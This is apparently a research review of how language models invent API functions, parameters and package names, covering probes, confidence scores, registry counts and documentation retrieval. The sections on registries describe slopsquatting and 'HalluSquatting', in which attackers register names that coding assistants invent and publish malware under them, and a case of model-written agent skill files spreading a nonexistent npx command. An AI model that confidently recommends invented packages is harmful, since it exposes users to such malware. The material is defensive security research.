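In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) asked Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. The model answered 235 correctly, refused 147 and got 402 wrong. Every refusal was on a question about events after the model's training data ended, and nearly all of those questions mentioned a year. The model never refused obscure questions about earlier events, although it got two-thirds of them wrong. The mention of a year seems to have triggered the refusals, and requests for API functions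 rarely include one.

Kazei searched 32,768 features and found one that made the model start a refusal, but none that marked an invented answer. The model seems to invent answers by default when a fact is missing. *HalluSAE* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2026), however, found that a small set of features in Gemma-2-9B accounted for most of the internal difference between false and true answers. The two studies used different models and methods, so both results could be right.

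Strengthening the refusal feature in Qwen3-1.7B made the model begin its responses to all 30 questions tested with words such as "As of", the usual start of its refusals. But only about a third of such openings led to a refusal. After the rest, the model gave an answer.

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested 12 models and found that the ability to recognize names is more widespread than the tendency to decline to answer. The test used the names of 1,200 real Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities, plus 240 invented names. Brzezinka trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's hidden state, to tell the two groups apart before the model began its answer. In the largest model from each of four families, the probe ranked a real name above an invented one 86% to 93% of the time. A classifier given only the spelling scored 79%, so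 part of the signal may come from how the names look.

Three of those four models never refused, in 1,600 answers each. The fourth, Gemma-4-12B, refused 52% to 64% of questions about real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of those about real cities. Whether a model refuses to answer about something unfamiliar therefore depends on the subject as well as the model. If developers focus on preventing false claims about people, models could continue to guess about software just as often, though Brzezinka did not test this.

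The study also links familiarity to frequency. In models with extra training on Polish text, the familiarity score rose with a subject's Wikipedia page views, with average correlations of 0.28 to 0.57. In Gemma-4 and Qwen3, the correlation was at most 0.11. Brzezinka could compare versions from before and after the extra training for two of the Polish models, and the correlation rose by about 0.17 in both.

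Qwen3-14B could often recognize a name as real without being able to recall facts about it. The probe worked well on this model, but the model answered only 16% of questions correctly even for the most popular tenth of the subjects. A programmer asking for an option of a real but obscure library needs the model to recall facts about that library.

### Training models to decline

Some developers have published how they train models to decline questions they can't answer. Google's report on Gemma 2, which Ferrando and colleagues quote, states that including training examples that encourage refusals improved the model's scores on factuality tests. According to Kazei, Meta's developers tested Llama 3's knowledge, looked for questions that it answered confidently but wrongly, and generated refusals to those questions to train it on.

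This may have had a large effect. Of the 488 questions about recent events in Kazei's test, Llama 3.2 3B answered one correctly and refused 475 of the other 487, or 97.5%. Qwen3-1.7B, whose developers describe no such step, answered 95 correctly and refused 147 of the other 393, or 37%. The training may also have reduced the number of correct answers, but the models differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

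The same procedure should be easier to apply to APIs than to general facts, because names can be checked against a schema. A developer could ask the model for thousands of functions and options, find the ones it confidently invents, and train it to express doubt about those. This improvement would not raise the model's score on the usual benchmarks.

### The probability of an API name

For function names, a model's token probabilities are a more direct signal than familiarity. Jain and colleagues measured a model's confidence in a call by taking the lowest probability among the tokens of the function's name.

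Suppose a model writes the invented Azure function `get_latest_upgrade_details` as four tokens, with these made-up probabilities:

| Token | Probability |
|---|---|
| `get` | 99% |
| `_latest` | 97% |
| `_upgrade` | 98% |
| `_details` | 42% |

The mean is 84%, which looks fairly safe, but the minimum is 42%, which shows that the model was unsure how the name should end. One wrong token makes a name invalid, and the easy tokens around it raise the mean. A check with an 80% cutoff would therefore flag this name if it used the minimum, but not if it used the mean.

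Multiplying the probabilities instead would give the chance of the whole name, here about 40%, but it would penalize long names. A name with eight tokens at 95% each has a product of only 66%, although its minimum is 95%.

Jain and colleagues left the arguments out of the score because many of them have several acceptable values. For example, a model may give a low probability to a particular file name only because the programmer could have chosen another. So the score doesn't directly test for wrong arguments, which are common in GPT-4o's calls to rare functions.

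Across several models, API calls were more often valid when the model's confidence was higher. The researchers describe the correlation as strong but show it in a graph, with no single number for how closely confidence matched the share of valid calls. They also looked up documentation when confidence fell below a cutoff, which worked best between 70% and 80% for StarCoder2-3B.

Their results for GPT-4o show that a confidence check misses some errors. In one experiment, they flagged a call if its function name was missing from their list of real functions or if the model's confidence was below 80%. The check flagged 135 of the 267 tasks with rare functions, but GPT-4o had failed on 164. So in at least 29 failures, the model named a real function with at least 80% confidence but chose the wrong one or gave it the wrong arguments.

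Confidence can also be high for a nonexistent name that follows a strong convention. CodeLlama wrote `getReact` instead of `willReact`, which is the kind of mistake that could get a high confidence score. Low confidence can also be harmless, such as when two real functions would both work.

### Predicting errors in whole programs

Other researchers have tried to predict from hidden states whether generated code is wrong. In *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Klassert (2026) collected programs that four open-weight models wrote for LiveCodeBench, a set of algorithm problems, and BigCodeBench, whose tasks require the use of libraries. Klassert labeled each program by whether it passed the benchmark's tests and trained probes to predict the result.

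On LiveCodeBench, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.90, meaning it ranked a correct program above an incorrect one 90% of the time. Guessing would score 0.50. A probe that used the hidden state at a single token did as well as more complex ones that used hidden states from across the whole program. For comparison, the best feature that Ferrando and colleagues found for predicting wrong factual answers scored 0.73.

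Klassert also tested whether probes could find the faulty line. In programs already known to be wrong, the probes ranked it among the top three lines 81% of the time in the best setting. The task was much harder when the set also included correct programs, which is closer to what a programmer faces when they don't yet know whether there is a bug. Accuracy also tended to fall on real software projects.

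These figures don't measure how well the probes detect invented names. Klassert counts code as a hallucination if it fails to run or doesn't do what the task asked, so errors in the algorithm count too. *CoHalLo* (2025) also trains a probe on hidden states, to identify hallucinated parts of a program and rank its lines by suspiciousness. A test limited to function and option names, with correct labels taken from a schema, would be more useful here.

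Hidden states may also add little to what the output already shows, even when a probe on them scores well by itself. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) built a strong detector from the information available in a model's output, then added hidden states to it. This raised the AUROC by about 0.004 on open-ended tasks and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones.

Detecting an error is also easier than correcting it. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), which studies code generated by a different type of language model, cites work by Roy and colleagues, who could use internal directions to detect signs of hallucination but not to correct it. Kazei tried strengthening the direction associated with correct answers and saw no sign that this gave the model new knowledge. Such adjustments cannot supply the name of an option that the model never learned.

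### Probability and stated confidence

A model's token probabilities are separate from the confidence it expresses in words. In Kazei's test, refusals had high probabilities because "As of my knowledge cutoff" is a stock phrase that is easy to continue. The average probability per token was about 90% in correct answers and 86% in the rest, with a lot of overlap. The five wrong answers with the highest probabilities averaged about 95%. Averages over a whole answer are probably less useful than the score for API names because they include many easily predicted words.

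Asking the model whether it knows something doesn't solve the problem either. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a player, film, city or song, it leaned toward "yes" even for unknown ones. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made "yes" less likely for known items, so the internal signal has some influence on what the model reports, but in normal use that influence was too weak to overcome the bias toward "yes".

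The difference is even harder to see in code, where a function call looks the same whether the model gave its name a probability of 99% or 42%. Any warning has to go in a comment or the surrounding text, and models sometimes write one but provide the invented code anyway. A code editor with access to the token probabilities could highlight doubtful names, but it would miss invented names that the model gave a high probability.

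## Counts from package registries and reports from the field

Invented package names are easier to count than any other invented detail. Most public Python packages are on the PyPI registry and most JavaScript packages are on npm, and anyone can look up whether a name exists there. To check a parameter, a researcher needs the schema for the right version of the library. In the newest large count, from 2026, five models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned.

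### The 2024 baseline

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues collected 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples from 16 models of 2023 and 2024 for *We Have a Package for You!* (2024). About half the prompts were popular questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow. A language model wrote the rest from the official descriptions of heavily downloaded packages.

The researchers collected package names in three ways. They searched the responses for installation commands such as `pip install`, which appeared in 7% of the output. They also showed each model its own code and asked which packages the code needed. They then repeated the original task and asked which packages would help with it. They counted a name as invented if it was missing from a January 2024 list of the registry's packages.

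The models named 2.23 million packages, and 19.7% did not exist. The averages that IT Brew reported, 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones, come from this study. The three commercial models were all from OpenAI. In Python, the rates ranged from 3.59% for GPT-4 Turbo to 26.12% for the smallest CodeLlama model.

According to SecurityWeek, the security researcher Bar Lanyado had earlier asked four models more than 40,000 "how to" questions, and each model had a hallucination rate above 20%. Spracklen and colleagues found rates four to six times lower than his for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

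### What the invented names looked like

Few of the invented names were simple misspellings. Only 13.4% of the distinct Python names were within two characters of a real package, and 48.6% were at least six characters away.

Stale details were very rare. Only 133 of the 76,489 distinct names belonged to packages that PyPI no longer hosted. Transplanted details were more common. About 8.7% of the names were real JavaScript packages that the model had recommended for Python.

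Spracklen and colleagues also took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. Random guesses would vary more, so the models seem much more likely to produce some false names than others. But in the main tests, the researchers had almost eliminated randomness when they asked for package names. If they used the same setting here, it would explain some of the repetition.

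Some models could later recognize package names they had invented. When the researchers asked whether a given name was a valid Python package, three of the four models tested were right more than 75% of the time. CodeLlama called most names valid, a bias that Gemma 2 2B also showed.

### The same prompts in 2026

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 responses. The fourth version of the paper, from November 2026, replaces all the earlier figures. The table shows the share of package mentions that were invented and the share of all responses that contained at least one invented package.

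| Model | All mentions | Python | JavaScript | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per mention but the lowest per response. It gave no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts, and a response without code can't contain an invented package. Churilov ran it at its lowest reasoning setting to save money, so it may do better in normal use.

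DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model, has a rate close to those of the closed models, so the large gap between open and commercial models in the 2024 results has disappeared among these five. The gap probably remains for small models. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, and on average 24.7% of the Python packages they named did not exist. One of the eight, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, invented 48% of the packages it named.

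Churilov concludes that the 2026 models are about level with the best commercial models of 2024. The comparison is rough because the two studies collected package names differently. Churilov took them from installation commands and import statements, the lines that load the code a program needs. Spracklen and colleagues deliberately ignored import statements and asked the models for package names instead.

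The older study's method produced many more names, with about 3.4 packages per sample from GPT-4 Turbo, compared with about 0.8 per response from Claude Haiku 4.5 in the newer study. A model asked to recommend useful packages may name less familiar ones, so similar percentages don't show that models have stopped improving. Spracklen and colleagues also published their prompts, so the newer models may have been trained on them, which would make the 2026 rates too low.

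### Correct code that looked like an invention

Import statements caused the largest error in Churilov's earlier versions. A Python package can have one name on PyPI and another in code. Programmers install `PyYAML`, for example, but write `import yaml`. A researcher who looks up `yaml` in the registry is checking the wrong name, and may count correct code as a hallucination.

The fourth version removes these cases with a public table that matches import names to packages. If a model's answer also included an instruction to install the import name, Churilov still checked that name, because the installer would look for a package with exactly that name. The correction removed between 144 and 207 mentions per model. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it accounted for 189 of the 296 removed mentions. Most of the others were packages that already existed when the model named them or names that no registry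 would accept.

Churilov checked every remaining name against the live registries in two rounds, using two methods for each registry, to avoid relying on old lists. A name still counted as invented if someone registered it after the model had written it.

Some errors probably remain, because the table covers only about 1,157 common import names, and they could affect the comparison between languages. Spracklen and colleagues found more invented packages in JavaScript than in Python, and Churilov found the reverse for all five models. In JavaScript, the name in an import statement is normally the package's own name, so any uncorrected import names would raise only the Python rate. Churilov notes that the difference remains after the correction, but uncorrected names could still explain part of it.

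Modules that come with the language can cause a similar error, because they need no installation and so don't have to be in the registry. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, counting them as packages would have raised the average hallucination rate for Python from 24.7% to 32.3%. Churilov found no such cases.

### Names that several models invent

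All five models invented the same 104 names, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript. These make up under 5% of the 2,282 distinct names the models invented, but 42% of all mentions of invented names.

Churilov suggests two causes. One is that tutorials and forum posts often call a package by an informal name or by the name of one of its modules, and all model developers train on much the same public text. The other is that models extend naming conventions too far. For example, the web framework Ember has modules with names such as `@ember/service`, which are correct in an import statement. But these modules come inside Ember's main package, so a command to install one by itself fails.

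An invented package name can closely resemble a real one. In one response, Claude Haiku 4.5 loaded `@opentelemetry/auto`, which doesn't exist, on the line above `@opentelemetry/auto-instrumentations-node`, which does. Both names follow the naming pattern of OpenTelemetry, a set of tools for monitoring software.

The overlap is consistent with the 2024 study if models invent many different names once or twice and a few shared names often. In that study, 81% of the invented names each came from only one of the 16 models. The theory of arbitrary facts doesn't explain the shared names well, because under that theory nothing would lead different models to the same wrong answer. Naming conventions and misleading text in the training data explain them better.

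### How often someone registers an invented name

Anyone can register an unused name on PyPI or npm for free, and neither registry reviews a first upload. An attacker can therefore publish malware under a name that models invent and wait for people to install it. This attack is called slopsquatting. Andrew Nesbitt writes in *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025) that Seth Larson suggested the word to him in April 2025, while they were discussing registries' records of requests for nonexistent packages. Those records could reveal which invented names people try to install.

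In the same month, Spracklen told IT Brew that there were no confirmed attacks of this kind, although people were almost certainly trying. Churilov has since measured how often anyone registers the names. In April 2026, Churilov sent a list of names that all five models invented to PyPI's security team and the security company Socket, then published it by mistake the next day. The list stayed public for six months, which made it possible to test whether publication attracts registrations.

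Publishing the names made no detectable difference to how often people registered them. People registered one of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, about 1% of each group. The main test compared published names with unpublished names of similar length and frequency that four of the five models had invented. People registered none of the 87 published names in this test and two of the 101 unpublished ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in registration rates runs from a decrease of 6.9 percentage points with publication to an increase of 2.5.

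The experiment was too small to reliably detect a rise from 1% to less than about 10%. The archive that held the list had only 20 downloads, so few people seem to have seen it. A widely read list could have a different effect.

Registrations are also not always attacks, because researchers and companies reserve names to protect users. Of the 25 new packages, one had contained malware that npm removed, one was an empty package and one was a declared reservation. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22. There is no evidence that anyone installed the malicious package on a model's advice.

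The models suggested at least 23 other names that had once hosted malware, which the registries had already removed. Some of these may be stale details rather than inventions, because packages with those names once existed.

Slopsquatting also makes registry lookups less reliable for detecting invented packages. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *Package Hallucinations*, point out that once an attacker has registered an invented name, it passes any check for whether the package exists. A count like theirs would also miss it, so the 2024 rates are lower bounds.

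### An invented command that spread

In the best-documented case from the field, which involved no attack, Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido registered the npm package `react-codeshift` in January 2026. By then, 237 GitHub repositories already contained instructions for AI agents to run it. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traced the name to a single set of changes from October 2025, which added 47 model-written "skills" (text files with instructions for an agent to do a task), apparently without anyone reviewing them.

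The name combines two real tools for rewriting code automatically, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. The skill files also gave realistic file paths inside the nonexistent package. DeepSeek-V3.2 similarly made up options for `dotenv-vault-lite`, another package that does not exist.

Most of the 237 repositories were direct copies of the original, and none was a major project. An empty npm package typically gets 60 to 100 downloads on its first day, from automated scanners and mirrors, and then none. This one kept getting one to four a day. Eriksen attributes these to agents following the skill files, which is plausible, but download counts don't identify who made the request. The case shows that a name can spread by copying after a model invents it once, so the rate at which models invent names doesn't fully measure people's exposure to them.

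In July 2026, a team from Tel Aviv University, the Technion and the software company Intuit also described "HalluSquatting", an attack on AI assistants demonstrated in experiments. Attackers register the names of resources that coding assistants invent, according to the OECD's *HalluSquatting Attack Exploits AI Coding Assistants to Spread Botnet Malware* (2026). The experiments showed that the attack can work against popular tools, but did not measure how often criminals use it.

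### Whether popularity matters

Neither large study reports how the rate of invention varies with a package's popularity. Invented packages have no downloads to measure, but researchers could group the prompts by the popularity of the package that would solve the task. The prompts based on package descriptions would suit this, but they came from the 5,000 most-downloaded packages for each language, so few of them involve truly obscure packages.

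Some indirect evidence comes from comparing newer and older prompts, which both studies separated by date. The newer prompts were questions from 2023 and descriptions of packages that became popular that year, while the older ones covered packages that were popular earlier. All 16 models in the 2024 study invented more Python packages for the newer prompts, which Spracklen and colleagues attribute partly to when each model's training data ended.

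That explanation doesn't work for the 2026 models, which show the same difference even though they were almost certainly trained on text from 2023. They invented 3.10% of packages on the newer Stack Overflow questions and 2.28% on the older ones. For the prompts based on descriptions, the rates were 5.44% and 4.79%. Subjects that were already popular before 2023 have probably accumulated more public text, so the difference fits the idea that models do worse on rarer things. But neither study counted that text, and the newer tasks may simply be harder.

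The 2024 study also found that models that named fewer distinct packages invented packages less often. The GPT models, which had the lowest rates of invention, mostly named a small set of well-known packages. A model can therefore avoid some errors by choosing popular software.

### From packages to parameters and options

A model has no such choice when a user asks for an option of a particular library. It has to get that library's names right, however obscure. Options also tend to be rarer in training data than the packages they belong to, because most programs use only a few of them. For both reasons, models probably invent options more often than packages.

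In another test, GPT-5.5 invented 6.1% of the parameters it listed for changed NumPy functions, a higher rate than any of the five 2026 models had for packages. *HalluHard* likewise found more invented function calls than invented packages. But no study gives a way to convert between package rates and rates for parameters or function calls. The package rates also exclude false names that users supply, which many models accept far more readily than they invent names themselves.

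Invented package names are more useful as evidence about causes. Names carried over from JavaScript, names that extend a convention too far and names shared by several models all resemble mistakes that models make with functions and parameters. Invented functions and parameters don't carry the same security risk, because an attacker can register a missing package but can't normally add a missing option to someone else's software.

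### A feature that became real

The owner of the software can add an invented feature, though. *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists* (Holovaty, 2025) describes a case at Soundslice, a website that turns pictures of sheet music into music that users can play back. Its error logs began to fill with screenshots of ChatGPT conversations containing guitar tablature written in plain text, a format the site had never supported.

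Adrian Holovaty was puzzled for weeks, until he tried ChatGPT himself and it told him to import this kind of tablature into Soundslice. The company considered posting disclaimers but decided to build the feature. Holovaty was glad to help users but uneasy about developing software in response to misinformation.

The company learned of the mistake because someone read the record left by the failed uploads, not through a registry or schema check. The advice was false at first but became true once the company built the feature, so whether an answer counts as a hallucination can depend on when it was given.

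### What developers report

Surveys cover far more programmers than individual cases, but they measure opinions. The newest edition of Stack Overflow's annual developer survey (2026) received 30,903 responses from 169 countries. In the 2025 edition, 46% of respondents distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33% trusted it, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026). Only 3% trusted it highly. The most common complaint was about answers that are almost right.

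An invented parameter in otherwise correct code fits that complaint, but so do a faulty calculation and a misread request. The figures therefore can't show how often models invent details or whether they do so more for rare features. The respondents also aren't a random sample, since Our World in Data notes that frequent Stack Overflow users are more likely to see the survey. It also notes that the question about using AI changed in 2026, which makes usage harder to compare between years.

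Self-reports can show whether programmers expect mistakes and which ones slow them down. These reports probably miss mistakes that cause no visible trouble, because someone whose program ignored an invented setting may never learn of the error.

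## Trials of giving the model documentation

Documentation contains the correct name of almost every public function and option, so an obvious remedy for invented names is to show the model the relevant page before it answers. In several trials, this greatly increased the share of valid code. But a search can return the wrong page, which makes models worse at calls they would otherwise get right, and some models still rely on what they learned in training even when given the right page.

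### How documentation retrieval works

Jain and colleagues tested documentation retrieval on CloudAPIBench, their set of AWS and Azure tasks. Their system works in four steps:

1. The model reads the unfinished program and drafts the next call.
2. The system keeps only the words in the draft that relate to the API and uses them to search an index of AWS and Azure functions.
3. It puts the documentation for the best match at the top of the program, under a line telling the model to use it as reference.
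4. The model writes the call again.

The draft can be a good search query even if it names a function that doesn't exist, because invented names often share words with real ones. For example, the invented `get_latest_upgrade_details` shares "get" and "upgrade" with the correct `get_compose_deployment_upgrade_progress`. The search method, BM25, ranks entries by the words they share with the query and gives more weight to unusual words.

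### Which parts of the documentation help

The researchers gave StarCoder2-3B different parts of the documentation to find out which it needs. In this experiment, the search always returned the right function.

| Documentation in the prompt | Average length in tokens | Valid calls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 41.80% |
| Name only | 36 | 52.73% |
| Description | 79 | 53.22% |
| Specification | 53 | 86.82% |
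| Description and specification | 95 | 87.14% |
| Full documentation | 685 | 88.75% |

The description explains what a function does, and the specification lists its required and optional arguments. For the Azure function `delete_blobs`, the specification gives the function's name, the type of object it belongs to, the required argument `blobs`, and optional arguments such as `delete_snapshots`.

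Giving the model the correct name raised the share of valid calls by only 11 points, which suggests that much of its difficulty was with arguments. Giving it the specification more than doubled the share. The full documentation was 13 times as long as the specification but raised the share by only two more points. A specification contains little that isn't already in a schema, so software could produce one for any API that has a schema.

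### Why the wrong page does harm

To measure the effect of search mistakes, Jain and colleagues built a search tool that returned the right function's documentation only half the time. Compared with having no documentation, using this tool raised GPT-4o's share of valid calls from 38.58% to 47.94% on rare functions but lowered it from 93.66% to 54.63% on common ones. Its overall score fell from 66% to 51%.

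GPT-4o seems to have relied on whatever page it received. It scored 48% on rare functions, 53% on medium ones and 55% on common ones, all close to the share of searches that returned the right page, which was 50%. If it wrote a valid call every time it saw the right page for a common function, it wrote one only about 9% of the time when it saw the wrong page, although it could do these tasks almost perfectly without documentation.

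The other four models in this test lost 18 to 26 points on common functions, compared with GPT-4o's 39. GPT-4o may have lost more because it is better at following instructions, and the prompt told it to use the page. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

Even a poor search helps with rare functions, because the model seldom calls them correctly without documentation. StarCoder2-3B wrote valid calls for only 12% of them without help and 46% with a search that was right about half the time. For common functions, the search had to be right more than 80% of the time before the model did as well as it had without documentation. Returning two or more pages instead of one reduced the harm from a poor search but did not remove it.

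### Retrieving only when the model needs it

One way to avoid this harm is to search only when the draft looks doubtful. Jain and colleagues first tried keeping the draft and skipping the search whenever the draft's function appeared in an index of real functions. With this check, StarCoder2-3B's score on common functions recovered from 67% to 85%, slightly above its score without documentation. Its score on rare functions fell from 46% to 36%, because the check also accepts drafts that use a real function for the wrong job or with the wrong arguments.

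The next version of the system adds the confidence check described earlier, so it searches if the name is missing from the index or the model's confidence in it is below 0.8. The table shows the share of valid calls with no documentation, a search for every task, and selective search. In both search conditions, searches found the right documentation half the time.

| Model | Rare: none | Rare: always | Rare: selective | Common: none | Common: always | Common: selective |
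|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.58% | 47.94% | 55.43% | 93.66% | 54.63% | 94.15% |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 34.83% | 51.31% | 55.43% | 90.24% | 69.27% | 86.83% |
| Granite-Code-20B | 32.21% | 44.19% | 45.69% | 87.80% | 70.24% | 89.76% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 24.72% | 49.44% | 46.44% | 88.78% | 69.76% | 88.78% |
| CodeGemma-7B | 12.36% | 46.44% | 43.07% | 87.80% | 61.95% | 88.29% |

The selective approach removed nearly all the harm to performance on common functions. Only DeepSeekCoder-33B still scored lower on them, by about three points. GPT-4o searched on 3% of the common tasks and 51% of the rare ones, and its overall score rose to 75%.

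The three models that were best at rare functions without documentation also did better on them with selective retrieval than with constant retrieval, probably because selective retrieval left alone some correct drafts that a wrong page would have spoiled. The two weaker models, which had fewer correct drafts, did slightly better with constant retrieval.

These results depend heavily on the artificial search tool. If the search were nearly always right, constant retrieval would do little harm and the selective approach would have a smaller advantage. The researchers also found the best range for the confidence threshold by testing StarCoder2-3B on the same benchmark, which may make the results look slightly better than they are. Drafting a call and then rewriting it takes extra time, so they don't recommend the method where speed is crucial.

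### Terraform: from plain retrieval to a knowledge graph

A configuration file may need dozens of names from several pages of documentation, so how the system selects and arranges the information matters more. Nekrasov and colleagues compared several methods on the Terraform tasks that GPT-4o had done badly without help.

Plain retrieval treats the documentation as ordinary text and cuts it into overlapping pieces of up to 1,500 characters. The system converts each piece and the user's request into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. The prompt then includes the five pieces most similar to the request. A piece may contain only some of a resource's arguments.

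The knowledge graph has entries for resources, arguments, blocks and examples, and preserves their structure with links that record which argument belongs to which resource or block. The researchers took the structure from the provider's schema and the descriptions from its documentation. The system runs the same text search as before, but only to identify the relevant resources. It then looks up each one in the graph and gives the model the resource's required arguments and blocks, the names of its optional arguments, and an example.

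| Method | Accepted by Terraform | Accepted and suited to the task | Average tokens in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documentation | 37.2% | 27.1% | 175 |
| Plain retrieval | 70.2% | 52.5% | 1,432 |
| Knowledge graph | 80.3% | 58.4% | 1,462 |
| Graph with selected optional settings | 84.2% | 62.4% | 2,319 |
| Graph with rewritten descriptions | 83.2% | 62.6% | 2,418 |
| Graph with linked resources | 80.3% | 60.4% | 3,517 |

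Plain retrieval and the basic graph used prompts of about the same length, so the graph's advantage came from the choice and arrangement of information rather than the amount. Factual errors, most of them names that the schema doesn't allow, fell from 502 without documentation to 136 with plain retrieval and 61 with the graph. Missing arguments and blocks fell from 204 without documentation to 44 with plain retrieval and 39 with the graph.

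The basic graph left out the details of optional blocks. In one task, GPT-4o correctly added an optional block named `secondary_artifacts` but omitted `artifact_identifier`, which that block requires. The next version therefore added the optional settings that best matched the request. A further version replaced terse descriptions with ones written by a language model, to make the search more accurate, but this had no clear effect. The last version added any resources that the retrieved resources refer to. It solved some complex tasks that the other methods failed, but it also brought unnecessary resources into simple tasks.

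The paper reports the final success rate as 62.6% in one place and 60.4% in another. Both figures are correct. The graph with rewritten descriptions reached 62.6%, and the graph with linked resources reached 60.4%. The difference is ten tasks out of 457 and is not statistically significant, so "about 60%" is a fair summary. The abstract also states that technical validation reached 75.3%, but in the results that number is the share of accepted files that suited the task. Terraform accepted 83.2% of the files from the version with rewritten descriptions.

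Among the files that Terraform accepted, documentation did little to increase the share that did what the task asked. For GPT-4o, that share was about 73% without documentation and 73% to 75% with it. A schema lists the arguments a resource accepts but doesn't specify which resource the user needs.

The search was probably easier than it would be in practice, because Nekrasov and colleagues indexed only the 199 resource types that appear in the benchmark. Even so, it missed some of them, and in ten failed files that the researchers examined, 70% of the factual errors involved resources the search had not found. The researchers also tested only GPT-4o, and newer models can reproduce more of the schema without documentation.

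### Whether example code helps most

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Meet API Documentation*, tested the effect of examples separately, which the CloudAPIBench experiment did not do. They used four less common Python libraries with 1,017 APIs in total. Retrieving documentation improved the models' results by 83% to 220%, and removing the example code lowered those results more than removing any other part.

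However, the main experiment exaggerates the value of examples, because the example in the documentation was the answer to the task and a model could succeed by copying it. When Chen and colleagues used examples that didn't match the task, most models did better with no example.

Examples in a real manual fall between these two cases. They show valid code, but seldom for the programmer's exact task, and a manual with one or two examples per function can't cover every option. The parameter list is therefore probably more useful for rarely used options, as it was on CloudAPIBench.

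### A link instead of the text

One study suggests that documentation can lead models to invent more parameters. In the password-policy tests by Vaidya and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek and Llama 3 invented slightly fewer parameters when the prompt included the official documentation, while Gemini, o3-mini and, most of all, Cohere's model invented more. But o3-mini was also the only model that set more of the real parameters correctly with the documentation.

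But the prompt contained only a link to the documentation. The paper describes this as embedding the documentation in the prompt, although a model can't read a linked page without a tool to open it, and the researchers state that they used no retrieval. The models may have had only the address to work from. The result is a reason to paste in the text rather than a link, but it is weak evidence that documentation itself causes models to invent details.

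### When documentation conflicts with memory

A model most needs documentation when a library has changed since its training, but it may then have memorized the old version thoroughly. Ashik and colleagues created this conflict with their 270 changes to Python libraries. When the model was given full documentation instead of a short description of each change, more of the code ran, and the share of answers that used the new or updated function rose from 75% to 93%.

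Models were better at switching to a different function than at changing how they used a familiar one. With full documentation, 77% of the code ran when the task was to replace a deprecated function, 64% when the function was new, and 58% when developers had altered an existing function, often by changing a single parameter. For altered functions, two of the 11 models did worse with full documentation than with the short description. CodeLlama-13B fell from 42% to 14%, and GPT-4o mini from 78% to 70%.

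When the models were prompted to reason first and then compare their finished code with the documentation, the share of code that ran rose from 66% to about 74%. Most of the gain came from the comparison.

Some answers still didn't reflect the change. Asked to demonstrate `unique_values`, a new NumPy function, GPT-4o mini called the older function `unique` and named a variable `unique_values`. Among the 195 answers that didn't adopt the change at all, 42% disregarded it, 16% used only the old function and 12% mixed old and new. When the task involved a new function, 63% of these failures used an invented function, even though the real name was in the prompt.

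Memory does not explain all of these errors. GPT-4o mini set an option of SciPy's `cubature` function to `genz-malek`, which the paper gives as an example of an invented value. SciPy accepts `genz-malik`, so the model was one letter off. The small models in the study may also be bad at following long prompts.

These results seem to contradict those from CloudAPIBench, where GPT-4o trusted the documentation too much, but a model can follow a page about the wrong function and still miss a small correction to a function it knows. A wrong page on CloudAPIBench described a different function, and the model had only one call to write. In the tests by Ashik and colleagues, the documentation often differed from the familiar usage by one parameter, which is easier to overlook.

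### Coding agents in 2026

A coding agent can look up documentation several times before it writes any code. Sánchez-Fernández, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026) tested this with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro in *Agentic AI-Assisted Modeling for Production Scheduling*. The researchers, from the Universidade da Coruña in Spain, built the documentation tool themselves, so the evaluation was not independent.

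The models had to code six factory and warehouse scheduling problems for an IBM solver, using the Python library `docplex.cp`. In early trials, they often invented plausible functions, gave arguments the wrong names or order, and used features from related libraries.

The tool separates searching for names from confirming them. An agent first searches for an idea such as "no overlap" and receives a list of candidate names. It must look up any name before using it. The tool returns the complete entry for that exact name or reports that the name is missing, and it never substitutes a similar one. In one run, the agent looked up 15 names, and three lookups failed. The agent had put two of those names in the wrong module, and the third was not in the documentation. It corrected the two module errors before writing the program.

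This also keeps the prompt short. The library's full documentation takes up about 77,000 tokens, but a typical program uses only about 20 of the 333 functions, classes and methods it describes.

A script counted as correct only if it ran the first time and found the best known schedule. Scripts were correct 14.8% of the time when a model answered directly, and 59.3% of the time (32 of 54) when several agents divided the work and used the documentation tool. The agents succeeded in 29 of 36 attempts at the four easier problems but only three of 18 at the two hardest.

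This comparison both adds documentation and divides the work, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from documentation. Some indirect evidence suggests the documentation helped, because the models usually described the easier problems correctly in mathematical terms, whichever method they used, but failed when turning the description into code. The rules prevented agents from running a script and fixing it, as they normally would, so the scores understate what agents can do in practice.

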